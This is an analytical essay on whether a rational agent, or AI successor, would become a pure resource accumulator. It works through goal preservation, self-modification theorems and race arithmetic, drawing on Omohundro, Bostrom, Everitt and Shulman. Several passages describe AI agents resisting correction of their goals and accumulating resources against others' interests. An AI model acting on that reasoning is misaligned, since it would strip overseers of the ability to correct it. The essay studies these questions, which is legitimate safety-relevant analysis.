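# Would a Rational Agent Turn Itself, or Its Successors, into a Pure Accumulator of Resources?

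## What it would mean to become a pure accumulator

A pure accumulator is an agent that wants only to acquire resources or to expand. Writers on decision theory and the long-run future use the idea to ask what happens to agents with other aims when they have to compete. Suppose two rivals are settling the same empty territory. One wants land and energy so that it can fill them with people living good lives. The other wants only more land and energy, so it can use everything it captures to capture more, while the first has to divide its effort. If the first rival sees that it is losing, it could carry on as before, rewrite its own goals to match its rival's, or build an agent with those goals and hand over the territory. The question is whether either of the last two options could be rational for the losing rival, given what it cares about now.

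In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for their results, so the rivals could be firms, states or software as well as civilisations.

### Goals and the two kinds of accumulator

An agent's final goals, often called "terminal goals", are the things it values for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it wants only because they help it get something else. For someone saving for a house, money is an instrumental goal, and the house probably is too. A utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's final goals. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it calculates the act's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's score by its probability and adding up the results.

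Nearly every final goal gives its holder some reason to want resources. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a very capable agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how best to run it. Such an agent is an instrumental accumulator, meaning that it gathers resources to use for some other final goal. A pure accumulator, which some authors call a "locust", has acquisition as its only final goal. The two may look the same to an observer for a very long time, and the difference may only show once there are no more resources to acquire. Conversion is the change from an agent's old final goal to valuing acquisition for its own sake. It is full if the old goal disappears and partial if the old goal keeps some weight.

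These definitions suit an idealised agent that has settled goals and knows what they are. People often don't fit that description. Bostrom suggests that humans let their final goals drift partly because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Present AI systems may not fit it either. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that the leading language models have no primary terminal goal and take on the passing goals of millions of users. The idealised case is still the place to start, because unless the agent begins with a fixed goal, we can't say what it would lose by giving that goal up.

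### Three routes

The losing rival can become an accumulator, or put one in charge, in three ways. It can rewrite itself and continue as the same agent with a different utility function. It can build a successor that takes over its resources. Or it can appoint a subagent to act on its behalf, while the original agent continues to exist and may try to supervise.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure that your own goals do not change. They reason that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, made of the same stuff and open to the same kinds of tampering, so its future self is one more piece of the environment that it can shape well or badly. Both tasks are difficult for the same reason. The first agent starts with all the power, because it decides what the next one will be like,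 but the next one may be far more capable, and would then hold the power itself.

They also describe a small version of the accumulator. An agent that wants to save the world finds itself spending much of its time on a subgoal, making money, so it sets up a subagent that only tries to make money. The two agents now have different goals, and the subagent may propose plans that look like plain money-making but wreck the world in order to make more money.

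The routes differ in whether an agent with the old goal remains to object. None remains after an agent fully rewrites itself, whereas an agent that appoints a subagent is still there, with whatever power it kept. The successor route falls between these, depending on whether the predecessor retires and what instructions it leaves. It is the route AI companies have begun to discuss as a practical prospect. Estep quotes a 2026 publication in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and says the trend points towards a system that could design its own successor.

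### The decision rule

An agent should change its final goal only if it expects doing so to raise the expected value of U, its current utility function. The new goal matters to this decision only through its effect on the agent's later behaviour, as a drug or a change of job might. Omohundro and Bostrom concluded from this kind of reasoning that agents will usually protect their goals from change.

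Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the rule in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare agents that value the future in different ways.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will hold at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that gives full marks to everything. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its current function but forgets that a changed self will act differently, so it is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its current function and also predicts what the changed self will do. For that agent, the value of an act is

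E[ u(what happens next) + γ × V(what the agent it turns into will go on to do) ],

where u is the utility function it has now, V is future value as measured by that same u, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which starts out choosing optimally by this formula will make only harmless modifications: whatever it turns into will still act optimally by the original u. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug letting it set its own utility to a constant 1. The hedonistic version uses the bug. The realistic version sees that its future self would stop trying to win at chess, and leaves the bug alone.

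In their proof, Everitt and colleagues assume that what the environment sends back to the agent does not depend on the agent's self-modifications. They call this assumption mainly technical, and it is harmless for a chess program. But it matters for the two rivals, because it fails when competitors can inspect an agent's goals and treat it accordingly. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where changing an agent's goals changes how others behave.

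Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent which abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the change it is still pursuing the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. A critic in the online discussion of the paper answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing an act that prevents one.

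The critic seems right about any agent that plans ahead, but the losing rival does not need to settle the dispute. Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping a goal is not irrational, which does not give an agent a reason to drop one. An agent that considers becoming a pure accumulator because it is losing wants such a reason, and it can look for one only in its current goal.

The rule also assumes that the agent chooses competently. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the analysis to flawed agents. It finds that self-modification can misalign an agent with its original goal if the agent optimises imperfectly, but not if it merely has inaccurate beliefs. The damage from imperfect optimisation can grow exponentially. Such an agent might therefore become an accumulator through value drift, an unintended change in its goals, without ever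 judging that the conversion was worth it.

### Five options in numbers

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, let 100 units stand for the whole territory devoted to good lives. If the first rival loses the contest, it gets nothing, since the winner has no interest in good lives. Each option's score is the chance of surviving the contest multiplied by the units finally spent on the old goal.

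| Option | Chance of survival | Units spent on the old goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and spend along the way | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Convert fully | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Convert partly, leaving the old goal one-fifth weight | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Keep the goal, act like an accumulator until the rivalry ends | 85% | 100 | 85 |
| Hand over to an accumulating successor that returns half | 90% | 50 | 45 |

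Full conversion comes last, although no option in the table has a better chance of survival. Even if the converted agent were certain to survive, conversion would score 100% × 0 = 0 by the agent's current goal. A hedonistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would instead score conversion by the new goal, get 90% × 100 = 90, and judge it an excellent plan.

Conversion can be worthwhile only if that row contains a number other than zero, which could happen in three ways. First, resources could flow back to the old goal, which is what raises the successor's score to 45. Second, accumulators could serve the old goal as a by-product. If running a large expanding economy happened to produce 12 units of good lives, full conversion would score 90% × 12 = 10.8 and narrowly beat carrying on as before. Third, others could behave differently because of the change. Suppose a powerful neighbour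 will spare a reserve that already holds 30 units of good lives, but only if it can see that the agent has converted. Conversion then scores 30, even if the converted agent never spends anything on good lives itself.

An agent whose final goal is its own survival is an exception. Its options are scored by the survival column alone, so full conversion moves from last place to first, with 90 against 85 for imitation. Building a successor ties with conversion only if the agent counts the successor as itself. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives often place final value on their own survival. He also suggests that for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, continuity of goals may be a key part of survival. If survival is understood that way, a different agent has replaced the original after conversion, and conversion again scores zero.

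### Where the views disagree

Those who hold that agents guard their goals base their case on the claim that a win by an agent with different goals is worth nothing to the agent it replaced. They can make this claim and still grant that accumulators are formidable competitors.

The case for imitation depends on the 85% and on the 100 next to it. Its defenders say that an agent with almost any goal can copy a winning strategy, lose little by doing so, and turn to its own purposes later. Some of them have worked this argument through for civilisations racing to settle the stars. A critic can dispute the 85% by arguing that keeping a second goal in reserve slows the agent down, and the 100 by arguing that the contest may never end or may use up most of the prize.

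People who think it can be worthwhile to rewrite one's goals also dispute the imitator's 85% chance of survival, for a different reason. If rivals can verify goals, they may see through an imitator and refuse it the deals or trust they would offer a real convert. On these numbers, partial conversion scores 12, so imitation stays ahead unless its chance of survival drops from 85% to below 12%. The gap narrows if a convert can keep more of its old goal and still satisfy its rivals. If the old goal kept half its weight instead of a fifth, with the same 60% chance of survival, partial conversion would score 30.

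According to the argument from selection, every score in the table is correct, but the survival rates, rather than the scores, determine what the world ends up containing. If equal numbers of full converts and imitators go through repeated contests, with survival rates of 90% and 85% per contest, the converts will outnumber the imitators almost ten to one after forty rounds, regardless of whether any of them thought converting was worthwhile. The dispute is then over whether the five-point gap is real and whether the contests go on long enough for it to matter.

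Whether delegation is the better choice depends on the successor's 90% chance of survival and the 50 of every 100 units it hands back. If the agent could survive 85% of the time by imitation, the successor would have to hand back more than 94 units to be the better choice, and the agent would need great confidence in its own design work to count on that. If the agent imitates badly and would survive only 40% of the time, a successor that returns half is better, with an expected 45 units against 40.

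## The case that a rational agent keeps its final goals

The rival losing the territory wants good lives and is considering whether to want land instead. The standard argument against making this change goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions. Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity and argued that it holds for a wide range of final goals and situations.

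### The argument step by step

An agent that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by its current goal, because it hasn't adopted the new one yet. Suppose it wants to bring about good lives. It predicts that its later self will use its skills and territory for this purpose if it keeps the goal, but for something else if the goal changes. The change would probably result in fewer good lives, so the agent judges it to be bad.

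Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, works through the argument for a paperclip maximiser, the field's standard example of a powerful AI with an arbitrary goal. If the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard for comparing them, and the standard it has is how many paperclips would be made if it adopted each goal. In most situations, keeping its current goal would lead to more paperclips.

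The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that ecosystems matter more, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did this was never a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure, and then to pursue that. This answer protects the argument, but if every voluntary change of goal shows that the agent had a more complicated goal all along, nobody can use the argument alone to predict what a given agent will do. For example, a settler that turns into a locust under pressure might have had the same goal from the start, which was to secure good lives, or land if it was losing.

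The usual illustrations involve a later self that works against the old goal. Omohundro imagines an arsonist who alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines a paperclip maximiser turning into a paperclip minimiser. A pure accumulator is a milder case, since it isn't opposed to good lives but wants the land for something else. While the contest lasts, it may do exactly what the old self would have done, because the old self would also have gathered land as a means to its goal. Conversion may then set back the old goal only at the end, when the old self would have started using the land for good lives and the new one doesn't.

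A loss that comes late can still be total. In Tarsney's formal model, the value of a position to an agent is the best expected result the agent can get from there, assuming it keeps maximising the same utility function. We ordinarily make the same assumption when we explain why resources are useful. The settler values land because a later settler will use it for good lives. Without that later settler, land that the convert wins is worth no more to the original settler than land that its rival wins.

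This is also why Bostrom considers goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software agents. An agent that cared only about good lives should prefer being replaced by a stranger with the same goal to surviving as a pure accumulator of resources.

Gallow, who is sceptical of other arguments in the same family, gives this one some support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's basic desires are random, and finds a bias towards keeping those desires. By Tarsney's account, Gallow does not find a similar bias towards seeking power. The bias makes possible agents more likely, overall, to protect their goals, but a particular agent in a particular situation may still choose otherwise.

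### When changing a goal would serve it

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe such situations. Omohundro lists three: the agent has preferences about its own utility function, it has to use a large share of its resources to store that function, or it wants to make its threats credible. Bostrom includes the first two and adds social signalling, where others can perceive an agent's goals and infer how it will behave, and social preferences, where others simply care what goals the agent has.

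Omohundro noticed that in such cases the utility function matters as a physical thing in the world as well as a guide to action. So if the losing rival only needs to act differently, it can do that without changing its goals. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote about evidential decision theorists, agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards its distant counterparts, because doing so is evidence that they are doing the same for it. But Bostrom adds that it would get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had that goal.

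The resources needed to store a final goal could lead a rational agent to simplify it, perhaps drastically, but not to give it up altogether. Bostrom allows that an agent may have reason to drop part of its utility function when storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. This condition seems to fit a settler competing to accumulate resources, which may carry its plans for good lives through ages of expansion without consulting them. But dropping a seldom-used part of a goal makes sense only because the saving serves the rest of the goal, and if the settler drops the whole goal, nothing is left to serve. Suppose the goal ties up a thousandth of the settler's resources. Dropping it would free that thousandth for expansion, but by the settler's present goal, the extra land would have no value, and neither would anything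 else it won after the change.

An agent's preferences about its own goals can justify full conversion for reasons other than competition. Omohundro's example is a system whose utility is the total time during which its utility function is defined as zero. To gain any utility, it must adopt that zero function, and then it has no motive to do anything. Similarly, a settler that placed final value on being the kind of agent that lives for expansion would have a reason to convert even without a rival. Omohundro thought such goals unlikely in practice, because designers care about what a system does and not much about how it represents its goals. Bostrom gives a similar example about people. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. They may want to become a person who cares in that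 way, or want experiences that come only with the change. Such preferences can also be a reason to refuse conversion. A settler that wants to be compassionate, and also wants there to be good lives, would set back both aims by becoming a locust.

Competition is most likely to trigger the exceptions that involve threats, signalling and other agents' preferences, because these all depend on what rivals can see. The change in goals may be small. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier to do business with. Its other goals may stay the same. A full change is also possible. Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser that agrees to one under threat, but it makes that choice by its present goal, having worked out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips.

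The losing rival has a serious competitor, and Bostrom was cautious about applying any of this to agents in that position. He wrote that when an agent may face others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways we don't fully comprehend and may amount to important qualifications.

An agent with several final goals may have reason to give one up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that staying alive can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal. Suppose the settler values both good lives and grand temples, and its neighbours attack anyone they know to be fond of temples. If it stopped wanting temples, it would lose them, but it might save so many lives that it comes out ahead by its present scoring. It would still have its other original goal, so this kind of change could make it a pure accumulator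 only if it already valued acquisition for its own sake.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

The argument assumes that an agent foresees how changing its goal would alter its later conduct, and that it scores the future by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when either assumption fails. Their ignorant agent lacks the foresight, and their hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. Only their realistic agent meets both conditions.

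A two-season contest is enough to show the difference. In the first season, the settler chooses its goal for the second. In the second, it either builds homes or seizes more land. Under the settler's present function, which gives high scores for good lives, building homes scores 0.6 out of 1 and seizing land scores 0. Under the function it could adopt, which gives high scores for land, seizing land scores 0.9. The figures are invented and ignore discounting.

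| Agent | How it scores the second season | What it expects to do then if it rewrites | Score for keeping its goal | Score for rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | By its present goal | Build homes, as it plans to now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | Seize land | 0.6 | 0.9 | Rewrite |
| Realistic | By its present goal | Seize land | 0.6 | 0 | Keep |

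The ignorant agent plans as if its present self will still be making the choices next season, so rewriting its goal seems to make no difference. If it does rewrite the goal, its later self seizes land, and the outcome scores 0 by the original goal. The hedonistic agent may predict that it will seize land, but it counts its later enjoyment of the result as a gain. The realistic agent makes the same prediction but doesn't count that enjoyment.

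Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each agent. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it has no reason to avoid a modification that ruins it. For the hedonistic agent, no plan beats the constant score of 1 that the chess program's bug provides. With a discount factor γ, that score adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that the model allows, which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

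The second result makes hedonism a poor explanation of why an agent would become a pure accumulator. An agent that could choose any goal, and cared only about its score, would choose one that everything satisfies, which is very different from wanting ever more land. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which the agent cares only about surviving to go on enjoying its score, and they compare it to a computer virus. Such an agent might well gather resources to defend itself, but it would be an instrumental accumulator because its aim would be survival.

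The proof that the realistic agent makes only harmless modifications proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a change that would make its next self respond badly, by the original function, to something it might observe. The agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring, so the change lowers the expected score at least slightly. Taking the same outward action without the change scores higher, so an optimal agent does that instead. Its next self therefore acts optimally too, and the reasoning repeats. An earlier proof by Hibbard (2012) showed only that some optimal agent never modifies itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. The newer proof covers every optimal agent of the realistic kind, however it breaks ties. But it does not rule out that the agent may turn into something that would behave terribly in circumstances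 its own choices never bring about.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they define that agent as one that maximises its original utility function while foreseeing its own changes. The theorems are more informative about how easily the protection fails. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent has an incentive to modify itself if its designers have it optimise its momentary utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Whether trained systems resemble the realistic agent is an empirical question, and experiments on language models now bear on it.

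The model's assumptions also rule out nearly everything on the lists of exceptions. Its utility functions can't depend on the agent's self-modifications, so the agent can't have goals about its own goals. The agent's observations can't depend on them either, so no rival can react to a change. Holding a utility function takes no resources, however complicated the function is. The informal argument and the proof therefore support the same conclusion, that an agent that foresees its changes and scores them by its present goal will keep that goal unless one of these assumptions fails.

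Neither of them establishes how much an agent would lose by converting. If the converted agent keeps behaving like the original for a long time, the loss may be tiny. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, two futures that are identical for the first n steps can differ in total value by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the first 1,000 steps are identical, the difference is less than 0.005, out of a possible total of 100. An impatient settler may therefore seem to lose almost nothing by converting.

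But discounting also shrinks the value of what the settler hopes to gain. If it has to spend those 1,000 steps gathering land and gets no good lives in the meantime, the last 0.005 is all the value it can gain, and converting would lose it. Impatience favours conversion only if converting brings some early benefit that has value under the settler's present goal, such as a neighbour's agreement to spare its existing towns. An impatient settler might accept that bargain where a patient one would refuse it.

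Everitt and colleagues point out that this protection has drawbacks. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist correction. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned, it will want to keep the current function instead. A pure accumulator would guard its goal for the same reason. Once the settler has converted, it will judge a return to good lives by how much land it would lose, and refuse. The settler therefore can't try conversion and change back if it turns out badly.

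### Does dropping a goal break any rule?

These arguments show that an agent that drops a goal usually serves that goal badly. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that this makes the agent irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. In their view, Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality. Bostrom also accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so he can't assume that a very intelligent agent will have reasons for its ends. And they argue that means-rationality does not apply to a goal the agent has given up.

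Whether this works depends partly on what means-rationality requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose a woman intends to catch an early train and believes she must set an alarm to do so. On the narrow-scope reading, that intention and belief require her to intend to set the alarm. On the wide-scope reading, she is required not to combine intending to catch the train and believing the alarm is necessary with not intending to set it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes three ways to comply with the wide-scope rule. She can decide to set the alarm, stop believing that she needs it, or give up her intention to catch the train.

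The wide-scope reading suits the timing argument, because dropping the goal is one way to comply. Some philosophers object that the rule treats all three ways of complying alike, although talking oneself out of a belief about the alarm seems less rational than the other two. On the narrow-scope reading, the requirement applies to the woman only while she wants to catch the train, so she also violates nothing once the goal has gone. But this reading creates a difficulty while she still has the goal, because keeping it may itself be a necessary means to achieving it.

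The delay objection is that a project that takes time needs somebody who will still be pursuing it later, so an agent that has the goal now should act now to keep it. Southan and colleagues reply that it is normally irrational to set oneself up to lack a necessary means, but not when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian threw away her brushes, she would wake up still wanting the wall blue but unable to paint it. If she doesn't press the button, she will wake up no longer wanting it blue, so she will have no wish to frustrate.

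The critic in the online discussion, who took the example of Marian from the paper, replies that this argument is wrong about when she fails to be rational. Means-rationality is about taking the means to an end, and people can do that and still not achieve the end because of bad luck. Marian breaks the rule on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, regardless of what she wants the next morning.

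Marian's case helps the critic on either reading of the rule because, between the decision and the loss of her wish, she still wants the wall blue, still believes the button is necessary, and doesn't intend to press it. The wide-scope rule forbids exactly that combination. An agent that could delete a goal the instant it decided to would never be in that state, so the timing argument looks better for instant deletion than for gradual loss. But even that agent would have only its old goal to guide the decision.

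Life insurance is a more ordinary example of the same problem. Suppose a dying parent wants her children to have enough money, but stops paying the premiums. When the policy would have paid out, she will be dead and have no goals, so the lapse never frustrates a goal she has at the time. Most people would still say she made a mistake, by her own standards, when she stopped paying. Southan and colleagues could treat death differently from a change of goal, but they would need a reason to, since in both cases the agent no longer has the goal when it goes unmet.

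The two sides also score the future differently. In an example from the online discussion, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A critic scores both options by Monday's goal and counts no failures if she keeps it and one if she drops it. Southan and colleagues count no failures either way, because by Tuesday she has no goal that refusing cake would fail. In symbols, the critic adds up u₀(outcome on day t) over all future days, where u₀ is her goal when she decides. The rival method adds up uₜ(outcome on day t), where uₜ is her goal on day t.

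An agent that maximised the second sum would be the hedonistic agent again, and would look for goals that were easy to satisfy. One reader of the paper suggested that the argument amounted to no more than this. Southan rejected the comparison. Southan's claim is only that dropping a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied, not that it satisfies the agent, and the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will rewrite themselves. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the argument without an account of how the agent weighs one future against another, which an agent has to do when deciding whether to convert.

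Much of the disagreement is over what it means to have a goal. Somebody who wants to finish a crossword may lose nothing by losing interest in it, but the dying parent wants her children to have the money whether or not she is there to want it. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, which covers both cases. The case for guarding one's goals is much stronger for the parent, and the utility functions of Omohundro, Bostrom and Everitt are like her goal. A function that counts the good lives in a territory gives a territory full of locusts a score of zero, even if nobody is left who cares about good lives.

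The timing argument also depends on the assumption that an agent that is irrational at no particular moment isn't irrational at all. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, which would block this step. For someone who wants to write a book, taking any one day off may never be clearly a mistake, yet they may still end up without a book through their own fault. The comparison with goal change is imperfect, because the procrastinator wants the book the whole time.

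On balance, the critics have the stronger argument for agents that care about outcomes, but Southan and colleagues deny only that abandoning a goal breaks a rule of means-rationality. They accept that preserving a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan also grants that a superintelligence might keep its goals for reasons unrelated to means-rationality.

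So even if they are right that the losing rival may convert, they give it no motive to do so, and it would be equally free to adopt an unrelated goal such as collecting stamps. Ends-rationality could supply a motive if there were good reasons to value acquisition for its own sake. But those reasons would also apply to a settler with no rivals, so they wouldn't show that competition makes conversion rational.

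If the timing argument is sound, it matters more for predicting what agents will do than for advising them. Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to draw conclusions about agents of almost any design. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent's utility function is final, even when the agent can alter it, only if the agent is purely fixated on maximising that function and intelligent enough to predict which of its actions would change it. An agent that lacks either trait might become an accumulator without having a reason to, and if Southan and colleagues are right, it might do so without making a mistake.

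## The case for acting like an accumulator while keeping the goal

An agent may have reason to change its behaviour even if it has no reason to change its goal. The losing settler could keep wanting good lives but spend nothing on them for now, and grab land exactly as its rival does. Shulman (2012), on the blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*, worked through this option for two civilisations that set out from neighbouring stars at about the same time to settle an otherwise empty universe.

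One civilisation, the Eudaimonians, turns star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives, while the other, the Locusts, cares only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can also expand at close to top speed and start using resources for welfare only once they reach the most distant galaxies they can. An even split with the Locusts, with no waste, is half as good for the Eudaimonians as having the universe to themselves. The 100 units for imitation in the earlier table therefore apply to an agent that outlasts its rival, while two well-matched settlers should expect about 50 each.

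The argument depends on how much carrying a second goal would slow colonization. Shulman expects both sides to use von Neumann probes, machines that travel to a new star, build copies of themselves there and send the copies on. Each probe has to carry an AI system, observations for navigation and a large library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to turn to welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to that. The probe's other equipment could weigh orders of magnitude more than its data storage, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make more difference than that.

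These figures are guesses, but a goal plausibly takes up very little space compared with what a probe must know to cross a galaxy and build a factory. One reader objected that rich, happy lives are probably harder to specify than simple pleasure. Shulman's post already included a way around this. The probes could carry only an instruction to obey further orders, which would travel behind the frontier. The Eudaimonians could then launch the probes before they had finished describing a good life, but the probes would need some way to tell genuine orders from forged ones.

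### How a small handicap grows

Whether a trillionth is small enough depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose two agents start level and reinvest everything they gain, but one grows faster than the other by d per period. After T periods, the ratio of their holdings is

e^(dT).

If d is a trillionth and T is 1,000, the faster agent is ahead by one part in a billion. If d is 1% and T is still 1,000, it holds about 22,000 times as much as the slower agent.

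The formula shows why the settler can't simply spend as it goes. If its holdings would grow by 5% a period and it spends a fifth of that growth on good lives, they grow by only 4%, which gives its rival the 1% advantage. After 1,000 periods, the settler holds less than 0.005% of their combined resources. It may still be much richer than when it started, so the loss of share hurts only if there is a fixed amount to divide or if the richer agent can take what the poorer one has.

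Settlers in space can't grow exponentially for long, because a frontier that moves at a constant speed encloses a volume that grows only with the cube of time. But even a small handicap in speed lets a rival that started behind catch up. If the Locusts start 10 light-years behind the Eudaimonians in some direction and travel slightly faster, they draw level after roughly 10 light-years divided by the handicap. In the table, the handicap is a difference in growth per period in the second column and a difference in speed in the third.

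| Handicap | Ratio of holdings after 1,000 periods of growth | Distance before a rival 10 light-years behind draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 1,000 light-years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 to 1 | 10,000 light-years |
| 1 in a million | 1.001 to 1 | 10 million light-years |
| 1 in a billion | 1.000001 to 1 | 10 billion light-years |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.000000001 to 1 | 10 trillion light-years |

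Once the faster probes catch up in every direction, they enclose the slower ones and take everything beyond. Shulman points out that in an endless universe full of unclaimed resources, any handicap would eventually lead to this. But our universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding faster than nearby ones, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within several billion light-years. With a handicap of one trillionth, the Locusts run out of reachable galaxies long before they catch up.

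They would also run out, though only just, if the handicap were one in a billion. At one in a million, the faster probes would overtake the Eudaimonians after 10 million light-years, not far beyond the nearest large galaxies, and take nearly everything. So a race between close neighbours requires almost perfect imitation, and Shulman's conclusion holds only if the slowdown is tiny, not just small. The arithmetic is harsher on the slower civilisation than a real race would be, because it assumes that the faster probes can fly straight through territory the slower civilisation has settled, and it leaves out random delays, which could easily outweigh a difference of one in a million on any particular route.

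The limit on distance comes from current cosmology. Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) assumes the same standard picture of a slowly expanding universe, and warns that a change in our understanding of physics could dramatically change such scenarios. If far more of the universe turned out to be reachable, handicaps that now look harmless would start to matter.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

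Other writers have made a version of the same argument that doesn't involve spaceships. It is called the strategy-stealing argument, after a proof in game theory about symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

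Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to a world that people share with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one, gain about as much influence, and decide later what to do with it. As with the probes that wait for further orders, an agent can copy an accumulator's strategy before it has worked out exactly what it wants the resources for.

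If the assumption holds, an agent's initial share of resources predicts its final share. If three settlers have equal land and equal skill, and two of them want good lives, the third has no strategy that the other two can't also use. So on average about two-thirds of the land should end up supporting good lives.

We shouldn't expect this to hold for every goal. A settler that wants its land left as wilderness can't copy a rival that mines everything. The symmetry argument also assumes the settlers' interests are strictly opposed, so that whatever one gains, the others lose. The game below, taken from an online discussion of this assumption and recast with the two settlers as players, shows what can go wrong without it.

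The first settler values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2, and the ruin of both at 0. The rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The first settler moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If it passes, the rival gets the same three options, but pressing the button now gives the rival the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

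The rival would press, because it can expect 1.8 (60% of 3) from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. The first settler can work this out, so it expects only 1.2 (60% of 2) if it passes. It can expect 1.8 if it presses first, but it gets 2 if it surrenders. So it surrenders, although it had the first move and could have done everything its rival could.

The first settler loses because it has more to lose from ruin than its rival does. The same would happen against any rival that places no value on the first settler's victory, even one that isn't a pure accumulator. Converting to a pure accumulator wouldn't help the first settler. Its converted self might press the button without hesitation, but that self's victories would be worth only 1.8, even if they still counted as the old settler's own. If the rival's victory were worth nothing to the first settler, as the Locusts' victory is to an agent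 that cares only about good lives, the settler would press the button and take its 60% chance. This weakness therefore affects settlers that would still get something they value if they lost, such as the good lives that a large expanding economy produces as a by-product.

### Advantages that are hard to copy

Critics of the assumption have looked for things an accumulator can do that an agent with other goals can't. Their main example is waste. A Locust reaches a new galaxy and burns all of it to get to the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would think this was crazy.

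How much the Locust would differ from the Eudaimonians depends on what the Locust counts. Suppose that burning a galaxy would win an agent x more galaxies on average, including any that those would help it win. The Eudaimonians should burn it if x is more than 1, because they end up with more to use. A hoarder, which wants to hold as many galaxies as possible, has the same rule. An expansionist, which wants to have reached as many as possible, should burn it whenever x is more than 0, since it has already reached this one and keeping it adds nothing. Only the expansionist gets an advantage from its goal, and only when x is between 0 and 1. The Eudaimonians could match it there, but they would lose part of a galaxy on average each time.

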